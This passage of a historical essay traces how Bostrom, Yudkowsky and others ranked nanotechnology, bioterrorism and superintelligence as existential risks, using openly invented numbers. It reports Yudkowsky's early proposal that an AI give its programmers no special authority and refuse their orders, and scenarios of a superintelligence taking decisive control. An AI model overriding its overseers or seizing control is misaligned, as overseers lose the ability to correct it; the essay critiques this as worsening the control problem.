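It also depends on knowing things that Bostrom's example takes for granted, such as how close a foreign laboratory is to success and whether a defence will come in time. Governments are often wrong about such things. The year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. Cremer and Kemp see a "clear danger" in basing authoritative recommendations on speculative thought experiments, and they give examples of governments that used emergencies to take more power. Bostrom could reply that he defended force only in a case where doing nothing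 would probably be fatal. His conclusion is hard to reject in that case, but some of the governments deciding whether it had arisen would want a war for other reasons. And if the country that refused had nuclear weapons, attacking it could cause the nuclear holocaust that he ranked second.

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, partly because it could shorten the period in which people could make dangerous replicators but couldn't yet stop them. He didn't propose using force against a country building a superintelligence without adequate controls, although a mistake in the superintelligence's goals could also kill everyone.

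## The argument for superintelligence before nanotechnology

By the time Bostrom's paper came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped start an organization to build a superintelligence, which he hoped to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He was barely out of his teens and had known about the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. In *The next 100 months*, an e-mail about the future he hoped for, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a "Singularity Institute" testing an AI in July 2007 on the world's spare computing power. On New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a detailed plan in *SITE*, with a target date of 2010.

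### Nanotechnology as the deadline

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) used "Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wanted to create it with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself, and would get better at this as it grew more intelligent. He considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology."

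To set the deadline, he estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, or perhaps sooner, and expected AI in about 2020 and the uploading of human minds in about 2040. Without a special effort, AI would come ten years too late. But he thought people could speed up AI fairly easily by investing in it, while uploading was too far behind. So he aimed for 2010, and preferably 2005. He granted that nanotechnology and AI might both develop more slowly, but he didn't want to count on having until 2020.

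Yudkowsky worried less about gray goo than about "nanowar", the large-scale military use of nanotechnology, which he called "far more likely, and far more deadly". He expected powerful organizations to develop the weapons as fast as they could and use them immediately for blackmail or attack, while people inside and outside those organizations tried to seize control. He admitted he found the particular steps hard to picture. A paper by Mark Gubrud, which Bostrom also cited on arms races, was among those that had convinced him.

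Yudkowsky's plan called nanotechnology "the primary deadline" for building AI, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. He feared the misuse, mostly by governments, of a technology other than AI. But this fear explains his hurry better than it explains his goal. He wanted a Singularity anyway, and wrote that it wasn't enough for humanity just to stay alive. If nanotechnology had looked harmless, he would presumably still have wanted to build an AI, but would have thought he had more time.

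The hurry influenced much of the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that a private effort could go fast enough, so he wanted volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software and companies to build an industry around it. He was prepared to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if necessary. He didn't think people should be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". If people who preferred the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human sabotaged AI projects, for example, they would make both kinds of superintelligence less likely and nanowar more likely.

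He also made plans in case nanotechnology arrived first. One was to build survival stations in space. Another was to design a seed AI in advance and run it on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, hoping that raw computing power would make up for the AI's lack of intelligence.

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Under the plan, it would pay for a first prototype, support the open-source programmers and eventually fund the seed AI. Yudkowsky guessed that the project needed about $100,000 to begin, with $300,000 available to last three years. After the institute opened, he added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete because a private research team might now be able to build the seed AI with fewer resources.

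### The AI's own goals

Yudkowsky's plan was for the AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next", and he seems to have expected it to decide well. He later considered this a bad mistake. In June 2001, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, more than 200 pages on how to give an AI good goals and make sure it kept them. Drexler endorsed it. A short introduction to the same ideas, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), had appeared on Kurzweil's website a month earlier.

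The institute's stated purpose was now broader than achieving superintelligence before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wrote that the founders had created it because they believed Friendly AI was "the best technological challenge to confront first". He still listed military nanotechnology, along with biological warfare and unfriendly AI, among the things that might destroy the world in the meantime.

Yudkowsky used Gandhi to explain how an AI able to rewrite itself could stay friendly. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he cared about people and knew that they would suffer if he did. A Friendly AI would likewise be able to change its goals but wouldn't want to. Yudkowsky therefore saw little use in restraints, and wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." But the same reasoning applies to bad goals. A machine with a terrible goal has no reason to change it,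 so the goals it starts with are extremely important.

Yudkowsky didn't want an AI that took orders from its programmers. Once it had matured, it would give their requests and moral opinions no more weight than anyone else's. He compared the kind of mind he wanted to Martin Luther King. He thought that a tool nobody could misuse would have to understand itself and its purpose, and would then no longer be a tool. A Friendly AI working in nanotechnology, for example, would enthusiastically develop defences and refuse to develop weapons.

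Building an AI that can refuse wicked orders is an answer to misuse, but it makes the control problem more serious. Such an AI could also refuse sensible orders, so if its goals are wrong, its makers may be unable to correct them. The answer also depends on the makers' honesty, because a programmer who wanted to rule the world could build an AI that obeyed him.

Yudkowsky next worried that many groups might each build a powerful AI. He compared this to turning over cards in a deck, because most of the AIs would be good but sooner or later one would be an aggressor. The risk grows with the number of AIs, much as it grows with the number of capable people in Joy's argument.

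He thought a Friendly AI would probably respond by becoming a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system. People could do what they liked with their own matter, but it would stop working if they tried to turn it into, say, a laser aimed at someone's house. He argued that people fear such power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that an AI need not share this tendency. He may be right about that, but an AI with mistaken goals could do just as much harm without any tendency to abuse power.

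In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's, partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the design. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom had similarly suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome after thinking about it carefully for a very long time.

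In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky also wrote that people sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built an AI. He answered that they would probably lose control of it like anyone else, with the same fatal result, and that well-meaning researchers at universities and companies were far more likely to lose control of one first. So he put off worrying about the terrorists. His answer ranks the control problem above AI misuse, because an attacker's intentions hardly matter if he can't make the machine carry them out. But this holds only until people learn how to control such a machine, after which the builder's intentions matter a great deal.

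### Differential technological development

Bostrom began his version of the argument with the difficulty of banning a technology. He thought governments probably couldn't stop anything with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal. He argued that people can instead change how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

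Bostrom called his alternative "differential technological development", which meant trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, people would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, they would try to have defences working before many independent powers could attack. He considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, but an advantage if it came from a country "we identify as responsible".

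Bostrom then applied the principle to superintelligence. He thought people would have to face its dangers at some point whatever they did. If superintelligence came first, it could advise them on policy and make nanotechnology advance much faster, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive that period without a superintelligence's help, and would then still face the dangers of superintelligence, which nanotechnology would do little to reduce. His main exception was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

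Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2001, writing that safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. The two didn't reach this view entirely independently, since Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's list of existential risks and Bostrom cited an earlier version of *Creating Friendly AI*. They differed somewhat on method. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up useful ones, while Yudkowsky thought it almost always better to choose a technology you like and accelerate it. He argued that supporters of a technology can do some good immediately, but people who want a ban achieve nothing until they have enough political power.

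In 2003 Bostrom repeated the ordering argument and said more about how a superintelligence might go wrong. A well-meaning team might give it a mistaken goal, such as manufacturing paperclips, with much the same result as in the giant calculator example. The machine might also create a world that people thought they wanted but then found to lack something essential, which they couldn't get back. Or its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" would minimize the total risk.

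Those two instructions can conflict. Care takes time, and the ordering argument is a reason to take less of it.

### How the order changes the total risk

Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky put numbers on this argument. The numbers below are invented to make it easier to see what the argument depends on.

Suppose that once replicators are possible, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses them to destroy humanity, until defences exist. Without a superintelligence, people need 30 years to build the defences. With one, they need 3. The superintelligence itself has a 20% chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive 30 dangerous years and then the superintelligence, so the total risk is

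1 − 0.99^30 × 0.80 ≈ 41%.

If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is

1 − 0.99^3 × 0.80 ≈ 22%.

So superintelligence should come first, by a wide margin, if its risk is the same early or late. The order reverses if the risk is 40% when people hurry but 10% when they wait and use the extra time to learn how to give a machine good goals. The total risk is then about 33% with nanotechnology first and 42% with superintelligence first. If waiting lowers the risk from superintelligence to 10%, hurrying is better only when the early risk is below about 31%.

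The result also depends on how dangerous replicators are. The third row of the table shows the case where they carry a risk of only 0.1% a year.

| Assumptions | Nanotechnology first | Superintelligence first |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators 1% a year; superintelligence 20% early or late | 41% | 22% |
| Replicators 1% a year; superintelligence 40% early, 10% late | 33% | 42% |
| Replicators 0.1% a year; superintelligence 20% early or late | 22% | 20% |

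In the last case there is little reason to hurry. Waiting would be better even if it only lowered the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 17%. Nobody has built the kind of replicator Yudkowsky feared, so the yearly risk from such replicators has so far been about zero, and racing to build superintelligence before them would not have made anyone safer.

Yudkowsky wrote that whether to launch an imperfect AI or wait should depend on how much safer a later one would be, compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime. In his example, where replicators already exist, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 19.2%.

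But he expected that waiting would usually make things worse. Computers were becoming more powerful every year, and with enough computing power a less able programmer could build an AI, perhaps even by accident, but it would be no easier to give the AI good goals. He also shared More's objections to relinquishment, that humanity wouldn't act as one and that less responsible people would carry on. If most countries banned AI, he argued, cheaper computers would still bring it within reach of uncooperative states, then of smaller factions and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

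This is a good objection to waiting if nobody studies the problem in the meantime, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought would happen under a ban. It is weaker if people use the time for research on goals. He expected that research to be short, taking at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. If he had thought it would take decades, his own argument about computing power would have been a reason to start it at once and delay everything else.

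In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to publish the code so that AI would arrive sooner, but he later became much less keen on speed. In an interview with the journalist Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined researchers working on an island, where they could study parts of the problem without their publications bringing the end of the world closer.

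### Why the machine's goals come first

Even someone who accepts the ordering argument and cares only about misuse has a strong reason to work on the control problem. In the first example, with superintelligence coming first, the total risk is about 22%. Removing all the danger from replicators during the three years would lower it to 20%, while halving the risk from superintelligence would lower it to about 13%.

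The argument relies on one machine to end the danger from malicious people. If its goals are sound, it does so within a few years, and if they aren't, it destroys everyone. Either way, the machine's designers have far more influence on the outcome than terrorists do. So a person could begin in 2000 by worrying about nanowar and soon spend nearly all his time on how an AI represents its goals, without ever deciding that nanowar was unlikely. Yudkowsky's work between 2000 and 2004 roughly followed this course.

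This conclusion holds only if superintelligence comes soon. If it is fifty years away, a perfect theory of its goals would not stop someone from releasing an engineered virus next year. Even on Yudkowsky's own estimates, AI would have arrived after nanotechnology unless people made an extraordinary effort, and the tools for altering viruses already existed. Bostrom took account of this in 2002, when he also recommended better disease monitoring, stockpiles of medicines and rehearsals of emergency quarantine, none of which has to wait for superintelligence. The ordering argument is no reason to neglect these measures, though a small organization that can run only one project might reasonably leave them to governments.

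The superintelligence must also be able to act decisively. Even if it designs a defence in an afternoon, somebody still has to build it and get it working in every country, including hostile ones. If the machine only gives advice, this could take most of the original 30 years. Faster progress in nanotechnology also helps attackers, so a superintelligence that answered everyone's questions might bring dangerous replicators forward along with the defences. The period without defences gets much shorter only if the machine, or whoever controls it, favours defence and can stop others from attacking.

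In 2003 Bostrom thought a superintelligence could probably end the danger from nanotechnology. He wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals. It could persuade people, block them or kill them, and might develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. But if AI improved gradually in many laboratories, no single machine could end the danger, and each might be a useful tool for its owner. AI misuse would then be a much more ordinary problem, and would begin well before anyone built a superintelligence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long later dispute about whether the change would be sudden.

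Whom a superintelligence serves matters more if it can act decisively. The calculation above counts only extinction as a failure, so an AI that obeyed a dictator would count as a success. Suppose that one in four of the machines that don't destroy humanity would serve only their makers, who then rule everyone else permanently. The chance of a good result from superintelligence falls from 80% to 60%, and the total risk if superintelligence comes before nanotechnology rises from 22% to 42%. This doesn't by itself favour developing nanotechnology first, since a faction could also take control of a superintelligence built 30 years later. It would if hurrying to build superintelligence made such a takeover more likely, for example because the quickest way to get enough money was to accept it from an army.

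Yudkowsky had given some thought to who would control the project. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and most of its other records, so that staff could leave and start again elsewhere if the board mismanaged the AI. This might help against an incompetent board, but it wouldn't stop a government from building its own AI in secret. Bostrom wanted the machine to benefit all humans and probably many other creatures, and thought the exact shares might hardly matter if everyone could have a very long and very good life. But a faction that wants power over other people may not be satisfied with a share. A general who expected nanowar could accept every step of the ordering argument and conclude that his own country should be first to build a superintelligence, and he would want it to follow his orders.

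## How bioterrorism and nanotechnology left the shared list, 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky and Bostrom were planning for weapons that nobody had built. During the same few years, an anthrax attack led the American government to spend billions of dollars on defences against biological weapons, and scientists publicly debated whether anyone could build a molecular assembler. By 2008, biology and nanotechnology each had their own specialists, who had little reason to discuss artificial intelligence.

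### Mousepox, anthrax and poliovirus

The Australian mousepox experiment that Bostrom cited became public in early 2001. The virus was supposed to make mice infertile, but it killed even some vaccinated mice. Bostrom reported that half of the vaccinated mice died, while *Dual-use decision making*, a later article on research policy, gives 100%. The summary of the scientists' paper mentions only "significant mortality".

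Any of these figures was worrying, because mousepox is a relative of smallpox. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, people feared that someone might make the same change to smallpox to get past the vaccine. The Australian government still judged it safer to publish, largely because it was more worried about an accident than about misuse. Without a warning, another group might alter a contagious virus in a similar way without realizing what it could do. Four years later, Kurzweil and Joy made the opposite judgement about the 1918 flu genome.

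A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. *Dual-use decision making* describes the investigation as inconclusive, though the FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the matter.

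If the FBI was right, the case fits Joy's argument only in part. Ivins was an individual who used biology to kill, but he didn't rely on knowledge alone, because he had worked on anthrax for decades and started with government spores. Anthrax also doesn't normally spread from person to person, whereas the mass destruction Joy described requires a weapon that keeps multiplying after its release.

In July 2002, a team led by Eckard Wimmer at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the published genetic sequence, without using any natural virus. This supported Joy's claim that rare materials would stop mattering. If scientists can make a virus from a computer file, locking up the last samples no longer guarantees that nobody else can get it. But Wimmer had studied poliovirus for most of his career, and his team's success revealed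 little about what an untrained person could do with the same file. Poliovirus would also make a poor weapon in countries where nearly everyone is vaccinated.

### Biosecurity becomes a separate field

In response, Congress required American laboratories to register with the government from 2002 if they kept any of the most dangerous germs and toxins. In 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs through Project BioShield. Civilian spending on biodefence rose from well under a billion dollars in 2001 to several billion a year. In 2003 the editors of leading scientific journals agreed that they would sometimes change or reject a paper because publishing it could do harm.

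In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the report with the term "dual use dilemma", for useful biological research whose results someone could misuse, in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015). Unlike Joy, the council listed specific kinds of experiment that deserved review, seven in all, such as those that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. It mainly wanted scientists to review such work before doing it, and didn't ask them to give it all up. The government then created an advisory board on biosecurity, which first met in 2005.

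The field also gained research centres, including one that D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. In June 2001, a few months before the anthrax letters, the centre helped to run the Dark Winter exercise, in which former senior officials acted out the response to a smallpox attack on the United States. The centre's staff started a journal, *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, in 2003. There were now people whose job was to provide the disease monitoring, stockpiles and quarantine rehearsals that Bostrom had recommended.

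These biosecurity specialists mostly studied how to prepare for outbreaks, while Bostrom asked whether humanity could go extinct. An official planning for smallpox needs to know how many doses of vaccine a city requires and how quickly nurses can give them, but not whether an engineered virus could reach every island and research station on Earth. So writers on extinction who left biology to the biosecurity field were partly leaving the question of extinction to people who weren't studying it.

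The field was also less thorough than one would expect from its budget. Imperiale and Casadevall, both microbiologists, thought people had largely ignored dual use until a dispute broke out over experiments that made H5N1, a deadly bird flu, more transmissible. They added that the debate had by then shifted mostly from security to laboratory safety, or, in this report's terms, from misuse to accident. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a career guide, still rates the worst biological dangers as "somewhat neglected", even though annual spending in the field is in the billions.

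The money gave a small organization a reason to work on something other than biology, but it did not show that the danger from biology had become small. Some of the spending may have increased that danger, because more laboratories now worked with dangerous germs and more people learned to handle them. If Ivins was guilty, the one serious biological attack of the period was carried out by someone who worked in a programme meant to protect people from such attacks.

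### Rees's bet

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, had no programme to run and continued to discuss the dangers together. In *Our Final Century* (2003), published in America as *Our Final Hour*, he put the odds that present civilization would survive to 2100 at no better than fifty-fifty. His estimate sounds far gloomier than Bostrom's, but it also covers a collapse from which people would recover. Rees counted both misuse and accident, which he called "terror" and "error".

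In the near term, Rees worried most about biology, for much the same reasons as Joy. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organized terrorists and about "individual weirdos" with the outlook of people who write computer viruses. Kurzweil had found it reassuring that most people who write computer viruses would stop if their viruses killed people. Rees was thinking of someone more like an arsonist, who might not stop.

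Rees publicly predicted on Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, that "bioterror or bioerror" would lead to a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. Covid-19 then appeared in Wuhan, China, where a laboratory had been studying related viruses, and killed well over a million people before the deadline. Whether Rees had won depended on whether the virus had escaped from the laboratory or passed to people from an animal. UnHerd reported that the bet was still open after 2020 for this reason.

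In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet by the end of 2024, according to a December 2024 article in The Spectator by the science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the virus probably did come from the laboratory. Rees would win if at least two of eleven named public health agencies had declared a laboratory origin more likely than not. None had done so when Ridley wrote, and he expected none to. Pinker explained in a letter to the magazine, *Betting men* (2024), that he and Rees had borrowed the test from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording was too vague. He wrote of "my winning the bet" but added that this didn't resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley he would put the chance of a laboratory origin at about 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had tilted that way.

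Pinker appears to have won on the agreed terms, although both men thought the event Rees predicted had more likely than not occurred. Even if it had, it would have been an accident. Nobody killed close to a million people with a biological weapon between 2003 and 2020. The bet was a poor test of how many malicious people there are because it covered both "bioterror" and "bioerror", so Rees could have won it because of an accident alone.

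### Posner on terrorism and AI

Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, gave terrorism far more attention than AI. His *Catastrophe* (2004) examines four dangers in detail: asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. He discussed superintelligent machines more briefly, accepting that they might one day have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees. He wanted governments to compare the cost of preventing each disaster with its expected harm. That method favours dangers whose probability people can at least guess and for which they know what prevention would involve. In 2004 a government could buy vaccines and restrict access to germs, but there was no obvious equivalent for making a superintelligence safe.

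### Drexler and Smalley on whether assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of nanotechnology, by which he meant new materials and better electronics. He thought assemblers were impossible and gave his reasons in Scientific American in September 2001. In 2003 he and Drexler argued about those reasons in four letters. Baum (2003) introduced the letters to readers of a chemists' magazine in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

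Smalley argued that because many atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, an assembler would need a separate "finger" for each atom to control the reaction completely. Fingers are made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit into the tiny reaction space. They would also be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger might not let go in the right place.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule in position, and the molecule would then react through ordinary chemistry. Enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, both work without fingers.

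Smalley then asked whether the assembler would work in water, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells. If it did, he argued, it could not make materials that are chemically unstable in water, such as silicon, steel, copper and titanium. If it worked without water, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that scientists hadn't discovered in centuries of work.

Drexler said molecular assembly would work dry. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right places and keep them from reacting with the wrong ones. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose something else to make. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually causes some reaction, but rarely the intended one. He thought the list of things anyone could reliably make this way would be "very, very short".

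By then Drexler and Smalley had reached their real disagreement, over how many useful reactions a machine could control by position alone. Neither could settle it by argument, because Drexler had only calculations, not a working assembler, and Smalley could not prove from his experience as a chemist that one was impossible. Smalley did now agree that an assembler could use something like enzymes, as Drexler's Foresight Institute emphasized, but he accepted only a machine with most of the limits of a living cell. The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he published his technical account. But a design can go unrefuted for a long time because few chemists think it worth refuting. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such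 systems would be able to do.

The dispute also affects whether the danger belongs under nanotechnology or biology. If Smalley was right that a replicator needs water and nutrients, then anything able to consume the biosphere would be more or less a living thing, with a living thing's weaknesses, and an attacker who wanted one would do better to study microbiology.

Smalley and Drexler both worried about what the public was being told. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. He told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Baum cited Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) as examples of how such ideas had spread, and wrote that Smalley believed the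 ideas threatened public support for research. Drexler thought it was more dangerous to reassure people falsely. He argued that because others could abuse molecular manufacturing, the United States and its allies had to pursue it vigorously, and that failing to do so would be like disarming unilaterally.

Federal funding favored Smalley's side of his debate with Drexler. According to KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), American nanotechnology policy already excluded molecular assembly. In the week their letters appeared, President Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, and most of the research that followed was on materials, electronics and medicine.

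### Phoenix and Drexler on runaway accidents

In 2004 Drexler gave up much of the nanotechnology scenario that had frightened people. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix, research director of a small group called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Summarizing the paper in *Times Higher Education*, Drexler wrote that systems that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient.

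Phoenix and Drexler proposed a desktop factory with its molecular machines fastened inside. These machines make small parts, which larger machines join into bigger ones until the product is finished. The product can be another factory if somebody supplies the plans and raw materials, so production can still double repeatedly, which is why the title includes the word "exponential". But the factory can't move around, feed on plants or evolve, so it couldn't turn into gray goo by accident.

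They accepted that someone could deliberately build a dangerous replicator, though it would be very difficult and bring little reward, and they wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. They thought the rapid production of ordinary weapons, which Drexler had warned about in 1986, was a greater problem, so they recommended treating the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control. Robert Freitas went further in *Molecular Manufacturing*, where he saw "absolutely no risk" of creating gray goo by accident at any point. He still thought someone might create it on purpose, and wrote that people could not risk "criminally irresponsible misuse" of powerful technologies.

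Phoenix and Drexler weakened only the case for accidental gray goo, so their argument should not have affected the first item on Bostrom's list, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. But the accident was the danger most people had heard of, and a reader who learned in 2004 that gray goo was a myth could easily have concluded that nanotechnology was no longer a threat.

### Whether people stopped believing in assemblers

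Nanotechnology may have fallen from first place because people stopped expecting assemblers soon, though the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Research money went elsewhere. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible, and their discussion of safety focused mostly on whether tiny particles might be harmful to breathe or swallow. Rees had discussed runaway nanomachines in 2003, but in a 2008 foreword on global dangers he mentioned nanotechnology only among the innovations that would make people richer.

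But the people who had taken assemblers most seriously didn't change their minds. Drexler and Freitas still thought assemblers were possible. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, rejected Smalley's objections and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to fight poverty and disease by the 2020s. Proper evidence would be someone who had ranked nanotechnology first and then lowered it because assemblers looked distant, but the letters of 2003 contain no example.

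The expected arrival date of assemblers also matters. Someone could decide that assemblers would not arrive by 2010 and still expect them by 2100. Yudkowsky would then lose his deadline and his reason to hurry, but nanotechnology would stay near the top of any list of risks that covered the whole century.

### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) thanked Bill Joy, among many others, for useful discussions. Rees wrote the book's foreword, in which he repeated his fear of "a fanatic or a weirdo" armed with synthetic biology and expected people to face the problem within ten to twenty years. He asked whether the global village could cope with its village idiots when even one might be too many. He wrote two sentences about artificial intelligence, and one of them was a question.

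The book collected chapters by different specialists. Its editors sorted the dangers into risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Biotechnology and nanotechnology each had a chapter under hostile acts, alongside nuclear war, nuclear terrorism and totalitarian government. Phoenix wrote the nanotechnology chapter with his colleague Mike Treder. Yudkowsky's chapter on artificial intelligence came under unintended consequences, alongside climate change, natural plagues and physics experiments.

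Joy had discussed malicious people and thinking machines together, but this arrangement put them in separate parts of the 2008 book, and AI misuse had no chapter of its own. The arrangement was sensible for an edited book, since few people can write well about both smallpox and machine intelligence, but it left nobody with the job of comparing the dangers.

### The Oxford survey

The Future of Humanity Institute made a very rough comparison of these risks at its conference on global catastrophic risks, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. In an informal questionnaire, it asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives some of the medians from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

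| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
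| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They didn't state how many people had answered, and they left out blanks, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents were attending a conference on catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than most people. Some rows also overlap, since wars include nuclear wars and might be fought with nanotechnology, so the rows can't be added together.

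Still, the survey is the best available check on the idea that Smalley had discredited the first item on Bostrom's list. Nearly five years after the exchange, participants ranked nanotechnology weapons joint first with superintelligent AI. They also thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident to end humanity, which agrees with what Drexler had been saying since the 1980s. No earlier survey exists for comparison, so their estimate for nanotechnology weapons may already have fallen. But if belief in assemblers did collapse among people who studied extinction, most of the collapse came after July 2008.

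By the participants' median estimates, an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but AI was two and a half times as likely to cause extinction. Counting only extinction therefore moved AI ahead of engineered pandemics. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many participants thought a superintelligence that killed a billion people would go on to kill the rest. For an engineered pandemic, the median for extinction was only a fifth of the median for a billion deaths.

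The questionnaire separated misuse from accidents for nanotechnology but not for engineered pandemics, which might begin with a terrorist or with a laboratory leak. Its only AI item was the total killed by a superintelligence. A participant who feared a machine with mistaken goals would have answered in the same row as one who feared a dictator with an obedient machine.

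## How the control problem became the first concern, 2006 to 2020

Artificial intelligence belonged under unintended consequences in the 2008 book, because almost everyone described in its chapter on the subject means well. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), had been drafted two years earlier. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that as far as he could tell there were no major works on the topic to cite, so he relied largely on his own analysis. By 2020 the best-known books on existential risk had the same emphasis as his chapter, with more about the AI itself than about malicious people.

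### Destruction by mistake

Yudkowsky argued that few people would push a button they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, but that people might push it if they were confident it did something else. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. Researchers might build a powerful program from parts that happened to work, without deeply understanding the whole, and still feel sure it would be friendly.

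Malicious builders hardly appear in Yudkowsky's chapter, and it describes no scenario where someone sets out to build a harmful AI. He mentioned malicious replicators when he discussed nanotechnology, and he asked in passing how much damage "an evil augmented human" could do, meaning someone with an artificially enhanced brain. His first thought was whether such a person could build a self-improving AI.

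An example with invented numbers shows why he could leave such people out. Suppose 1,000 groups can build a very powerful AI, one of them wants to destroy the world, and one in ten of the others is wrong about what its machine will do. There are then about 100 mistaken groups for every malicious one. If the number of capable groups rises tenfold, both kinds increase tenfold, so Joy's point about growing numbers doesn't change which danger is larger. The comparison would change if researchers learned how to give a machine good goals and published the method. There might soon be very few mistaken groups, while the malicious group would still exist and would have a more reliable machine.

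The argument also fits AI better than biology, because a virologist who keeps a deadly strain in a freezer usually knows what it would do outside the laboratory. The Australian researchers who altered mousepox were an exception.

Yudkowsky divided the mistakes into two overlapping kinds. In a technical failure, the program doesn't do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the programmers try to build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if it worked.

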